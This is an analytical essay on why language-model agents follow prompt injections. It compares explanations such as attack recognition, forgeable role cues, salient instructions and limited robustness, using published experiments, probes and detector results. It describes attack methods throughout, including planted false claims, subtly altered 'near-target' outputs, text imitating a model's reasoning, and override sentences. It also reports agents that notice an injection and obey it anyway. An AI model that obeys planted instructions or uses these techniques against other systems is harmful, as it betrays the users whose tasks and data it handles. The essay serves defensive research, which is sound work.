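Suppose a secretary pays an invoice because a letter with the employer's forged signature says to. Few people would say the secretary had the wrong goal. If the forgery was good, the secretary may not even have been careless.

Now suppose that the mailroom stamps every letter with its true origin, nobody can forge the stamp, and the secretary goes by the handwriting anyway. This is closer to a model with role labels, since the surrounding software adds the labels and can stop an attacker from forging them. If an afternoon of training would teach the secretary to check the stamp, the mistake is goal misgeneralization under the definition. That is an odd name for a loyal employee's mistake, because loyalty is about motive and the definition covers only behavior and how easily training can change it.

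Some injections contain false claims rather than instructions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, give the example of an agent settling a dispute over a damaged purchase. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorized total as $1,074.99. An agent that pays the larger sum has believed a false statement from someone with no authority over the amount, but it may have been trying to do the user's task throughout.

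The researchers wrote 1,343 such attacks for 90 cases, keeping the harmful outcome in each case the same and changing only how the planted text justified it. Without a defense, direct requests for the outcome succeeded 15.0% of the time on average across five models. Success rates were higher for false claims about the current situation (18.6%), false claims about which actions were available (19.0%), and false rules (21.2%). The other two types, false predictions of consequences and false readings of data, succeeded slightly less often than direct requests. False statements of fact therefore worked about as well as commands, which is easier to explain by a tendency to believe the wrong source than by a tendency to obey salient instructions.

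### A model that names the source and obeys anyway

Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that a request came from a web page, not from the user, and then carries it out. Role confusion doesn't seem to explain this, since the agent identified the source correctly. If the agent also knows that it should ignore instructions in web pages, this is the strongest behavioral evidence for the view that it follows salient instructions from anyone.

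The evidence is weaker if the developer's policy allows the agent to follow some requests from web pages, as the IH-Challenge rule does when read literally. An agent that followed such a request would be behaving as its developer intended.

A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its action, and internal measurements have the same problem. Dong and colleagues found that when an adaptive attack succeeded, classifiers could still detect the injection from the model's internal activity. They call this a "knowledge–action gap", but a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

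*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting an attack from resisting it. In models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a classifier could detect attacks from the first layer. When a model complied with an attack, the researchers replaced its internal state with an average state from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect in early layers, but in late layers it often made the model resist. Most of these attacks were in the user's message. When the researchers put attacks in retrieved documents, the replacement worked no better than random noise of the same size, so the result may not apply to the usual form of prompt injection.

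### An unreadable string

The gradient-based attacks by Zhan and colleagues added strings of tokens that often looked like gibberish. No person would mistake such a string for a message from the user, so limited robustness is the natural explanation when an attack succeeds. The other explanations can also account for it. The string doesn't resemble a familiar handwritten attack, and it may shift the model's internal activity toward the pattern that user text produces, or make the planted command more prominent than the user's request.

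A tester could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the string and changing the command and the page. If the string works only with one command on one page, that suggests a weakness specific to that input. If it makes the model follow many commands on many pages, it has probably affected something more general, such as how the model assigns roles or ranks instructions.

### A request that seems necessary for the task

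Many of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found presented the planted request as a step the user's task required. An agent that serves its user should take steps that really are required, such as filling in a required field on a form. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a detector that works from written rules, therefore exempts instructions that are necessary for the user's task. It also exempts content from a source the user named, so if the task is to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email don't count as injections. Any detector that exempts necessary instructions has to decide whether a step is really necessary when an attacker may be falsely claiming that it is.

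A gullible agent that serves its user and an agent that obeys anyone will both follow a convincing request of this type. A tester should be able to tell them apart by removing the claim that the step is necessary and leaving the command unchanged. The gullible agent's failure rate should then fall sharply, because it no longer has a reason to comply, while the other agent's rate should change much less.

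*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness. In one example, a user asks for a workshop announcement from notes that give a 10 a.m. start. A crude attack would make the agent abandon the announcement and print an unrelated word. A "near-target" attack would make it write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m., or with the organizer's private phone number added.

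Gong and colleagues wrote all the attacks before testing and allowed three attempts per item. On language tasks, the fixed baseline attacks succeeded on 3.2% of items against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model. Attacks written to elicit incorrect answers succeeded on 36.7%, and those written to elicit harmful answers succeeded on 18.4%. All seven models tested did worse against both types of near-target attack than against the baseline.

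Meta SecAlign often failed even though nobody had adapted the attacks to it. One rule that fits SecAlign's training items is to reject whatever departs from the user's task. That rule would produce the gap Gong and colleagues found, so the gap supports attack recognition in a broad sense. But a model that had learned to serve its user could also show a gap, because a small change to a legitimate answer is harder to notice than a change of task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also found that models use a hidden goal much more often when its topic is close to the user's request.

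### The argument from adaptive failure

It is tempting to conclude from the results of adaptive tests that the models never learned the intended goal. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An adaptive attacker can get the model to follow planted instructions.
2. A model that had learned to serve its user would not follow planted instructions, however the attacker worded them.
3. So the model did not learn to serve its user.
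4. It did well in training and on fixed tests, so it must have learned some other goal that coincided with serving the user there.

The first premise is true of most defenses researchers have tested. But a successful attack on a product isn't always a failure of the model named in the results, as Anthropic's tests with fallback models showed.

A single failure may also be partly chance. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from exactly the same state. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the agent complies from state *s*, and *ȳ* is the overall rate of compliance, then the share of the variation already fixed when the agent reads the injection is

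$$V=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

*V* ranges from 0, when the agent is equally likely to comply from every state, to 1, when it always complies from some states and never from the others. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning turned off and 0.62 with it on. For agents that reason, repeating a run reversed the outcome up to 35% of the time. One failure by such an agent is therefore weak evidence of a settled tendency to obey web pages, and a tester should repeat the same attack before drawing conclusions about the model's goal.

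Most of the disagreement is over the second premise, which assumes that having a goal means never failing at it. The secretary with the forged letter is a counterexample, and neural networks trained for many other purposes also fail when someone searches for inputs that defeat them. Defenders of the argument can weaken the premise to say that a model that had learned to serve its user wouldn't fail so easily. This version is more plausible, and it seems to be supported by how quickly ordinary sentences defeated Meta SecAlign. But it depends on how easily a model with the right goal would fail, and nobody has established that.

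The conclusion in step 3 also overlooks the possibility that a model partly learns a goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. The training episodes were short, and monsters were almost always present. In longer test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting the now-useless shields. It collected fewer shields than it would have if it wanted only shields, and it still collected some apples. The researchers place its goal between the intended one and the fully mistaken one. A language model may similarly have learned to give the user's instructions more weight than a web page's, but not enough to resist a well-chosen sentence.

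Step 4 requires the argument's defenders to say what the other goal is. "Follow any instruction" doesn't fit Meta SecAlign, which typically resisted dozens of versions of an attack before one worked. A proposed goal has to explain both why the earlier versions failed and why the last one worked. "Follow instructions that don't look like attacks" might do this, and so might "follow whoever sounds most like the user". We can test each of these by predicting which texts will work before trying them, since a goal we can describe only after seeing which attack succeeded explains nothing.

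### How much a failure should change our minds

A short calculation shows how little a bare failure tells us. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adaptive attacker has a 0.99 probability of success if the model learned only to recognize known attacks, and 0.90 if it learned to serve the user with limited robustness. Someone who considers these two explanations equally likely, and ignores the others, should respond to a successful attack by giving attack recognition a probability of

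$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52$$

The failure has moved their estimate from 50% to 52%. Three such failures would move it only to 57%, even if all three models had failed for the same reason and each result counted as independent evidence. The probabilities are invented, but a failure will change the estimate only slightly whenever both explanations make failure very likely.

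With the same numbers, a model withstanding the attack would be much more informative than a failure. That result would have a probability of 0.01 under attack recognition and 0.10 under limited robustness, so it would lower the probability of attack recognition from 50% to about 9%.

How the model failed can also be more informative than the fact that it failed. Suppose the attacker succeeds within 50 attempts using only ordinary sentences, and this result has a probability of 0.8 under attack recognition and 0.3 under limited robustness. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of attack recognition rises to 73%. But if models with the right goal also tend to fail this easily, the second probability might be 0.7, and the same result would raise attack recognition only to 53%. How strongly the Meta SecAlign result counts against limited robustness therefore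 depends on how easily neural networks normally fail.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when a tester changes only one feature of the text. Each cell in the table gives the prediction of one explanation in its pure form.

| Test | Attack recognition | Forgeable cues | Salient instructions | Limited robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
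| Plant a simple command that resembles no known attack | Model obeys | Model obeys if it sounds like the user | Model obeys if it stands out | Model ignores it |
| Have the real user type a phrase typical of attacks | Model ignores it | Model obeys if it sounds like the user | Model obeys | Model obeys |
| Make a planted command sound more like the user | Little change | More failures | Little change | Little change |
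| Make a planted command more emphatic | Fewer failures, if known attacks are emphatic | Little change | More failures | Little change |
| Ask the model who wrote the text it is about to obey | Web page | User | Web page | No clear prediction |

Asking the model who wrote the text is the least reliable of these tests, because the question may change how the model treats the text, and the answer may have little to do with what controls the model's actions. The emphasis test also needs care, because an emphatic command may sound more like a user or more like an attack. Better tests would vary these features separately. Researchers have moved the same text between roles and used a model's internal activity to measure which role it assigns to the text. Retraining a model on a few examples can also help, because the capability condition depends on how quickly retraining fixes the failure.

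*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) comes close to the test of emphasis. It hid instructions in invisible characters and compared neutral wording with wording that included an explicit command to disregard earlier instructions. The explicit command made Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply, as attack recognition predicts. It made Claude Sonnet more likely to comply, as we would expect if the model follows whatever instruction stands out. The right explanation may therefore differ between models, even two from the same company.

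## Evidence on which cues trained models use

Researchers have tried two approaches that can help distinguish between attack recognition, forgeable cues, salient instructions and limited robustness. One is to change a single feature of an input, such as the role a sentence appears in, and see whether the model's behavior changes. The other is to look for traces of the injection, or of its apparent author, in the model's internal activity.

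### Moving a sentence between roles

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and then tested whether its responses depended on message roles. They wrote 50 prompts in ten fields, including finance, law and health care. In each, the system message told an assistant to refuse certain requests, and the user made such a request. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to drop the restriction, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message, and sampled ten responses per prompt. The table shows how often the model refused.

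| GPT-3.5 | Override in user's message | Override in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

A system message has the authority to lift its own restriction, so a model that relies on roles should refuse less often in the second column. The original model did so to some extent, but the fine-tuned model refused almost every time in both columns. The training had removed most of the sensitivity to roles that it was supposed to strengthen. This suggests that the model learned to recognize attacks, since it rejected the override sentence wherever it appeared.

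The test has some weaknesses. A system message that forbids something and then cancels the ban contradicts itself, and refusing is a defensible response. Wang and colleagues also used one old model, one override sentence and their own reconstruction of OpenAI's data, so their result shows what this kind of training can do but may not hold for the models OpenAI sells.

### Training without any attacks

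In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the models could not learn to recognize attacks from this training. They then tested the models on attacks. The models were supposed to learn to treat all system text as instructions and all user text as data. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should answer "hypothetical" rather than discuss immortality.

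In the tests, the system message told the model to grant access only to someone who gave the correct password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to outwit a model. Training greatly improved Llama's results, but some simple attacks still worked, and the researchers found two shortcuts by examining them.

The first cue was the type of task. Llama wrongly obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks that system messages had set in training. To test whether this was a general habit, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. A model that relied on message roles would have changed its answers, but Llama's stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model much more robust.

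The second shortcut was nearness to the start of the text. When the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction, Llama's accuracy on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction had a much smaller effect. To check whether the sentences' meaning caused the drop, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead and, in a separate test, changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction as its distance from the start grew.

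This is good causal evidence, because only the position changed. It favors a broad version of the forgeable-cue explanation, since the model was identifying the source of a text by something that usually accompanies it. But position is less useful to an attacker than the type of task. Anyone can write a request that resembles a typical system task, but the owner of a web page can't move the page to the start of the model's input. The position shortcut instead weakens the developer's own instructions when they come late in a long system message.

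### Adding a gap between the roles

Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time with more data would never end, because each new training set could contain new shortcuts. They suspect that models rely on shortcuts because the real signal, a few marker tokens between the messages, is weak. They strengthen this signal by changing the tokens' position numbers. If the last system token has the number *k*, the first user token would normally have *k* + 1. They give it *k* + 1 + *d* and continue numbering from there, so the order within each message stays the same. They chose *d* = 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma, based on validation data.

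The table shows the share of attacks each version of Llama handled correctly. The last two columns show separate additions to the basic training.

| Attacks | Original model | Basic training | With swapped examples | With position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
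| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

On Llama, the gap helped a lot against one set of attacks and a little against two, but made the model slightly worse on the fourth. Swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on every set. Gemma gained more consistently from the gap, rising from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. It was already at 99% or above on the other two sets. The gap was more useful against the second shortcut. When the researchers also trained on the swapped examples and put extra sentences before the main instruction, models with the gap consistently beat those without it.

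Adding the gap reduced Llama's accuracy on harmless password checks only slightly, from 98% to 96–97%. But the experiments involved only two roles in a fixed order, whereas an agent's input alternates between many messages and tool results. The experiments also used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the gap.

### When harmless text resembles an attack

Li and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by giving defended models harmless prompts that share some feature with attacks. They start from a condition on the training data. Let *z* be the label of an input *x*, either harmless or attack, and let φ(*x*) be a surface feature, such as position or the presence of a certain word. They expect a model to learn the surface feature when

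$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the inputs are attacks, there is one bit of uncertainty about an input's label. If every attack comes at the end of the data and nothing harmless does, knowing the position removes all of that uncertainty.

If the labels are correct, intent determines the label, so it also removes the full bit of uncertainty about the label. No surface feature can carry more information than that, so the condition can't literally hold. A weaker version of the argument still works: a model may learn a surface feature that predicts the label about as well as intent does and is easier to learn. The formula describes a classifier, while StruQ and SecAlign train a model to answer one instruction and not another, but the same reasoning applies if *z* stands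 for which instruction to answer.

For the position test, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and asked for answers to both. The table shows how often each model failed to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Defense | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
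| Llama | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama half of the table is weaker evidence than the other half. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in the field reserved for outside data. The system message asked for both answers, so the model should have given them, but StruQ and SecAlign train models to leave questions in that field unanswered. A model that had learned exactly the intended rule might therefore also have left the second question unanswered. The 90% figure for Llama with StruQ doesn't show that the model was relying on position.

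In the Mistral prompts, both questions were part of the instruction and there was no data field. The intended rule gives no reason to skip the second question, yet the defended models skipped it most of the time. This supports the hypothesis that the models learned to recognize attacks, and that they treat text late in the prompt as one of the signs of an attack.

Even the Mistral result has another possible explanation. Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer, so a model that answered the first question and stopped would count as refusing the second. StruQ and SecAlign train on items with a single response each, which may teach a model to answer once and stop. A model fine-tuned on the same items without injections would have shown whether this was the cause, but the study didn't include one.

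The comparison with undefended models is also uneven, because the study's appendix indicates that those models saw each question alone. A smaller test avoids this problem. The researchers gave 173 prompts of five questions each to both the undefended Mistral model and its StruQ version. The undefended model kept responding throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on. So the fine-tuning caused the change, though it's unclear exactly what the model learned from it.

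The test design in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) could settle some of this. It inserts a question at the start, middle or end of a text that the user wants translated. A model that leaves the question out of the translation has ignored it, one that translates the question has correctly treated it as data, and one that answers it has obeyed the text. Li and colleagues' test can't distinguish a model that treats late text as data from one that discards it.

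### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

In another test, Li and colleagues asked models whether each of 113 harmless prompts was an injection. Every prompt contained three words common in attacks. The undefended Llama model misclassified 8 of them, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the numbers were 3, 17 and 0. These differences are small and inconsistent, and neither defense trains a model to classify prompts.

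The evidence is better for separate detectors. ProtectAI's detector flagged 53.9% of the harmless prompts, and removing the trigger words cut that to 23.8%. For Lakera's detector, the rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms must have had another cause. The words acted as a shortcut for ProtectAI's detector, but this finding doesn't apply to models trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

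The topic test provides the weakest evidence. The researchers used it to check whether defended models do worse on subjects absent from their defense training. Average accuracy on three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ, for example, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so a general loss of ability would produce the same result. The reported averages for five of the six models also match those from the two-question test, so the drop may mostly be the same position effect counted again.

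### Measuring which role a model assigns

All these tests rely on a model's answers, so they can't show whether a model that obeys a web page has mistaken it for the user. Ye and colleagues tried to find out by measuring how the model represents roles internally.

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property off these numbers. To build role probes, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of the five usual role labels, from system to tool output. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only what the labels did to the hidden states. If *h* is a token's hidden state, the probe gives role *r* the probability

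$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

where the weights *w* and *b* come from training. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. They accepted a probe only if it also worked on real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

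They then tested text whose style conflicted with its label. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with everything labeled as user text. In a larger test on four models, they relabeled the user's messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, which creates the same mismatch as a prompt injection. Average Userness was still between 76% and 88%, and the probability for tool output never exceeded 20%. In these measurements, a text's style had a much larger effect than its label.

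Position had a similar effect on the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for the system role, while a properly labeled system message placed 100 tokens into the input scored about 5%. Wang and colleagues had not trained this model, but the result agrees with the start-of-text shortcut they found.

### From role confusion to successful attacks

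Ye and colleagues' diagnostic attack places text that imitates the model's own reasoning in a user message or a web page. Across six OpenAI models, it succeeded on about 60% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 4% or less for the plain requests and for standard jailbreaks. Absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when a second model reworded the text to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the planted text also fell, from 79% to 29%.

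The researchers also tested ordinary injections, in which a web page tells an agent to send a private file to a stranger. Across 1,000 attempts, only the text around the command varied. They measured the Userness of the command itself and grouped the attempts by score. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

Some of the surrounding texts claimed that the command came from the user, so perhaps those texts were just more persuasive. To check, the researchers fitted a model of the probability of success, *p*:

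$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

*U* is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. *D*_user is 1 if the surrounding text attributed the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and *D*_tool is defined the same way for a tool. With the claimed source held constant, a rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by *e*^0.601, or about 1.8, so Userness helps predict success even when the claimed source is known.

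These results are the most direct evidence for the forgeable-cue explanation. Attack recognition doesn't explain why the same command succeeds so much more often when the model's internal state marks it as the user's. However, the agent experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, and none of the models had StruQ or SecAlign training. Nobody has reported the same measurements for Meta SecAlign, the trained defense whose failure most needs explaining.

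### Whether role confusion is the cause

Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a cause of successful attacks, but their experiments establish only part of that claim. They found that changing the wording of a text changed both the attack success rate and the probe's score, which measures the model's internal state. The wording could affect success without working through whatever the probe measures.

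A page that attributes a command to the user, for instance, might raise Userness and separately make a model more likely to comply, even if the model correctly identifies the text as part of a page. The regression reduces this worry, but it controls only for the claimed source, not for other differences in wording. A stronger test, which Ye and colleagues didn't run, would keep the text fixed and push the hidden states toward or away from the pattern for user text. If compliance rose and fell accordingly, role confusion would be the likely cause.

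The probe also can't show that a model has lost track of the true label. Its probabilities add up to 1, so a high score for one role forces the others down. If a model represented a passage as "tool output that sounds like a user", the probe still couldn't give both roles a high score. The labels did have some effect even when style contradicted them, since relabeling user messages as tool output lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. A second probe, trained on text whose style and label conflict, could test whether the true label is still readable. Until someone tries this, Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries don't exist inside the model is not fully supported by their evidence.

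### Traces of the injection itself

Other researchers have used probes to detect injections, and their success complicates the case for role confusion. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's hidden state before and after it read outside text:

$$\Delta = h(\text{request} + \text{outside text}) - h(\text{request})$$

A linear classifier given Δ could tell clean text from text with a planted task. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on six models of the time, even for types of attack absent from its training. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen injected input higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

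The signal partly depended on how the model interpreted the text. A question phrased as a direct instruction triggered the classifier, while the same question occurring naturally in a passage did not. The signal was weaker when the model was firmly warned that the text contained instructions it should ignore.

Dong and colleagues extended this work to agents, using eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested their probes on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from the probes' training, and the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979. Two of the models were also available in their original form, before any training to follow instructions or resist attacks. Probes on those versions scored 0.964 and 0.945, so the models' internal activity distinguished injections even without that training. On successful adaptive attacks, probes on two models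 scored 0.999 and 0.992, though nobody had designed those attacks to deceive the probe.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) argues that probes pick up features of the surrounding conversation. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite two similar warnings. Fomin found that probes can recognize which dataset an example came from and do much worse on a new dataset. Li, Fan and Zhuang found that length, position or visual appearance could account for one probe's nearly perfect score. Dong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in probes trained on few examples, though the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings narrowed with more examples.

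Even a probe without shortcuts may not detect whom the model represents as the author of a command. It learns to separate tool results that contain an attack from those that don't, and it could do so by detecting a command or suspicious wording. Successful detection therefore doesn't by itself contradict role confusion, because the model could still represent the injected command as the user's.

### Recognizing the danger and acting anyway

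Two results from Dong and colleagues bear more directly on whether models identify the source of a text. For the first, they wrote 128 statements about what a model might have detected. They began the model's reasoning with a question offering a statement and its opposite, and measured the probability of each answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the statement that best matched the probe was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The model's answers to that question alone identified injections with an AUROC of 0.947. This is hard to reconcile with the model having simply treated the injected text as the user's. But the question mentioned tool output, so it may have prompted the model to make a distinction it wouldn't otherwise have used.

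The second result comes from the same model's written reasoning. The researchers examined 634 steps at which the agent had just read an injection and the probe had detected it. Gupta and Tembey report that the model explicitly recognized the risk in 47.0% of these steps but did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk.

In nearly half of these cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk, so the failure can't be only that the model mistook who was speaking. The salient-instructions explanation fits these cases best, though limited robustness also fits if the model has the right goal but doesn't reliably act on the risks it identifies. The cases where the reasoning doesn't mention risk are less informative, because written reasoning can be incomplete.

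Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two open models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. They calculated how well each signal separated harmless inputs from successful attacks and, separately, from failed ones. Three of the five appear below.

| Signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
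|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection present (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Resemblance to system text (role probe) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The probe for the presence of an injection did better on failed attacks, and the other two did better on successful ones. One reading is that attack recognition and role confusion both occur in the same model. The model would strongly represent blatant attacks as dangerous, and these would fail, while attacks it represents as trusted text would tend to succeed.

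The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type, so other interpretations are possible. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that worked, and these made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. They also adapted the role probe to measure resemblance to system text instead of Userness, so the comparison doesn't directly repeat Ye and colleagues' test.

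Gupta and Tembey describe a related study, *BASIS*, in which Qin and colleagues trained separate probes to detect an injection and to predict whether it would succeed. The detection probes identified injections perfectly in six models (AUROC 1.000), but their scores predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. Probes trained on success averaged 0.953 before the model had written anything. Much of what decides the outcome can therefore be read from the model's internal state before it responds, but this information is not the same as whether an injection is present.

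## The case that these are ordinary limits of robustness

Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks and injections as "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. They note that attackers have also repeatedly defeated other published machine-learning defenses, including those against poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and leaks of private training data. On this view, a hard enough search will find inputs that make a neural network fail, whatever it learned. A successful prompt injection would then be weak evidence that a model serves the wrong party.

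We learn little about a model's goal from its failure if models with the right goal would nearly always fail too. The earlier calculation left open how often they would fail. Image classifiers and Go programs can help us estimate this, because it is clear what their developers trained them to do and researchers have studied their failures closely.

### Features that predict well and break easily

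Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because the classifier relies on real but fragile patterns in its data. Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label, +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature *f* is any number computed from the image, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ:

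$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose the first average is 0.2 for some faint texture, and the attacker can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps with ordinary photographs, but under attack the average falls to −0.3 and the texture indicates the wrong animal. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the classifier from using such a texture.

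To test whether these fragile features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each class a wrong label by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. They then altered each photograph very slightly until an existing classifier gave it that wrong label, and trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with their wrong labels. The new classifier correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It must have learned this from the tiny alterations, because the visible shapes in its training set were paired with the wrong labels.

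In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues edited the photographs to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. Standard training on the edited photographs produced a fairly robust classifier. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, although they don't rule out other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that don't exploit fragile features.

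### Is this different from matching surface patterns?

A model can learn a shortcut that works only in the training set, such as relying on the position of a question. It can then fail with no attacker present, as when the defended Mistral models skipped the second of two harmless questions. Limited robustness under attack doesn't explain that failure, because a fragile feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe keeps working on new, ordinary data and fails only when someone deliberately changes it. Writing that sounds like a user is closer to this kind of feature, since in normal conversations it usually does come from the user.

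Researchers disagree about how superficial fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) says they look like noise and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes dataset artifacts from features that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with meaningful patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance for most of the images.

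The account is compatible with the forgeable-cue explanation and helps explain why a model would learn forgeable cues. In training, if style predicts the source of a text well, a model that relies on style will usually get the right answer.

One apparent difference between the two cases is that a language model also receives role labels, which an attacker can't forge if the surrounding software works properly. But a network that has a reliable cue can still learn to rely on a fragile one as well. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the visible shapes also predicted the training labels, since every dog had the same wrong label, and the classifier still learned fragile features.

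### Attacks in plain language

An obvious objection to the comparison with images is that many successful injections are ordinary sentences that people wrote, whereas an adversarial image usually contains a change nobody would notice. Rando and colleagues note that people attack language models using techniques such as personas, long conversations and social engineering.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which apparently tested jailbreaks rather than injections, found that persuasion worked better than disguise. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that relied on obscuring the request had confirmed success rates of at most 0.2%, while persuasive requests made in a single message succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1.

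Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defenses "has more in common with the field of computer security" than with research on adversarial images. This conclusion is about how to find attacks, not why they work, so it doesn't contradict their claim that the underlying problem is the same. But a theory of imperceptible pixel changes can't by itself explain why a plausible sentence in an email works as an attack.

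Defenders of the comparison can reply that it never depended on the changes being small. Image researchers limited the size of the change partly so that the correct label would stay the same. In a prompt injection, the correct response stays the same however much the attacker writes, because the text still comes from a web page. The set of allowed changes, Δ, is therefore very large, and enlarging Δ can only lower the second average in the formulas above, so we should expect more features to fail under attack.

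This reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. Earlier, limited robustness meant that a model ignored planted instructions in nearly any normal wording and failed only on rare inputs. Attacks written in plain sentences that succeed after a few dozen tries are evidence against that narrow version. The broader version, that all networks rely on features an attacker can change, is consistent with this evidence, but it doesn't imply that the model has learned the intended rule about roles.

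Rando and colleagues also mention the more hopeful view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid a certain behavior in every context. This doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the right behavior depends on the source of the instruction. The model should send a file when the user asks for it but not when the instruction comes from a web page, so it can't simply learn never to send files.

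### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

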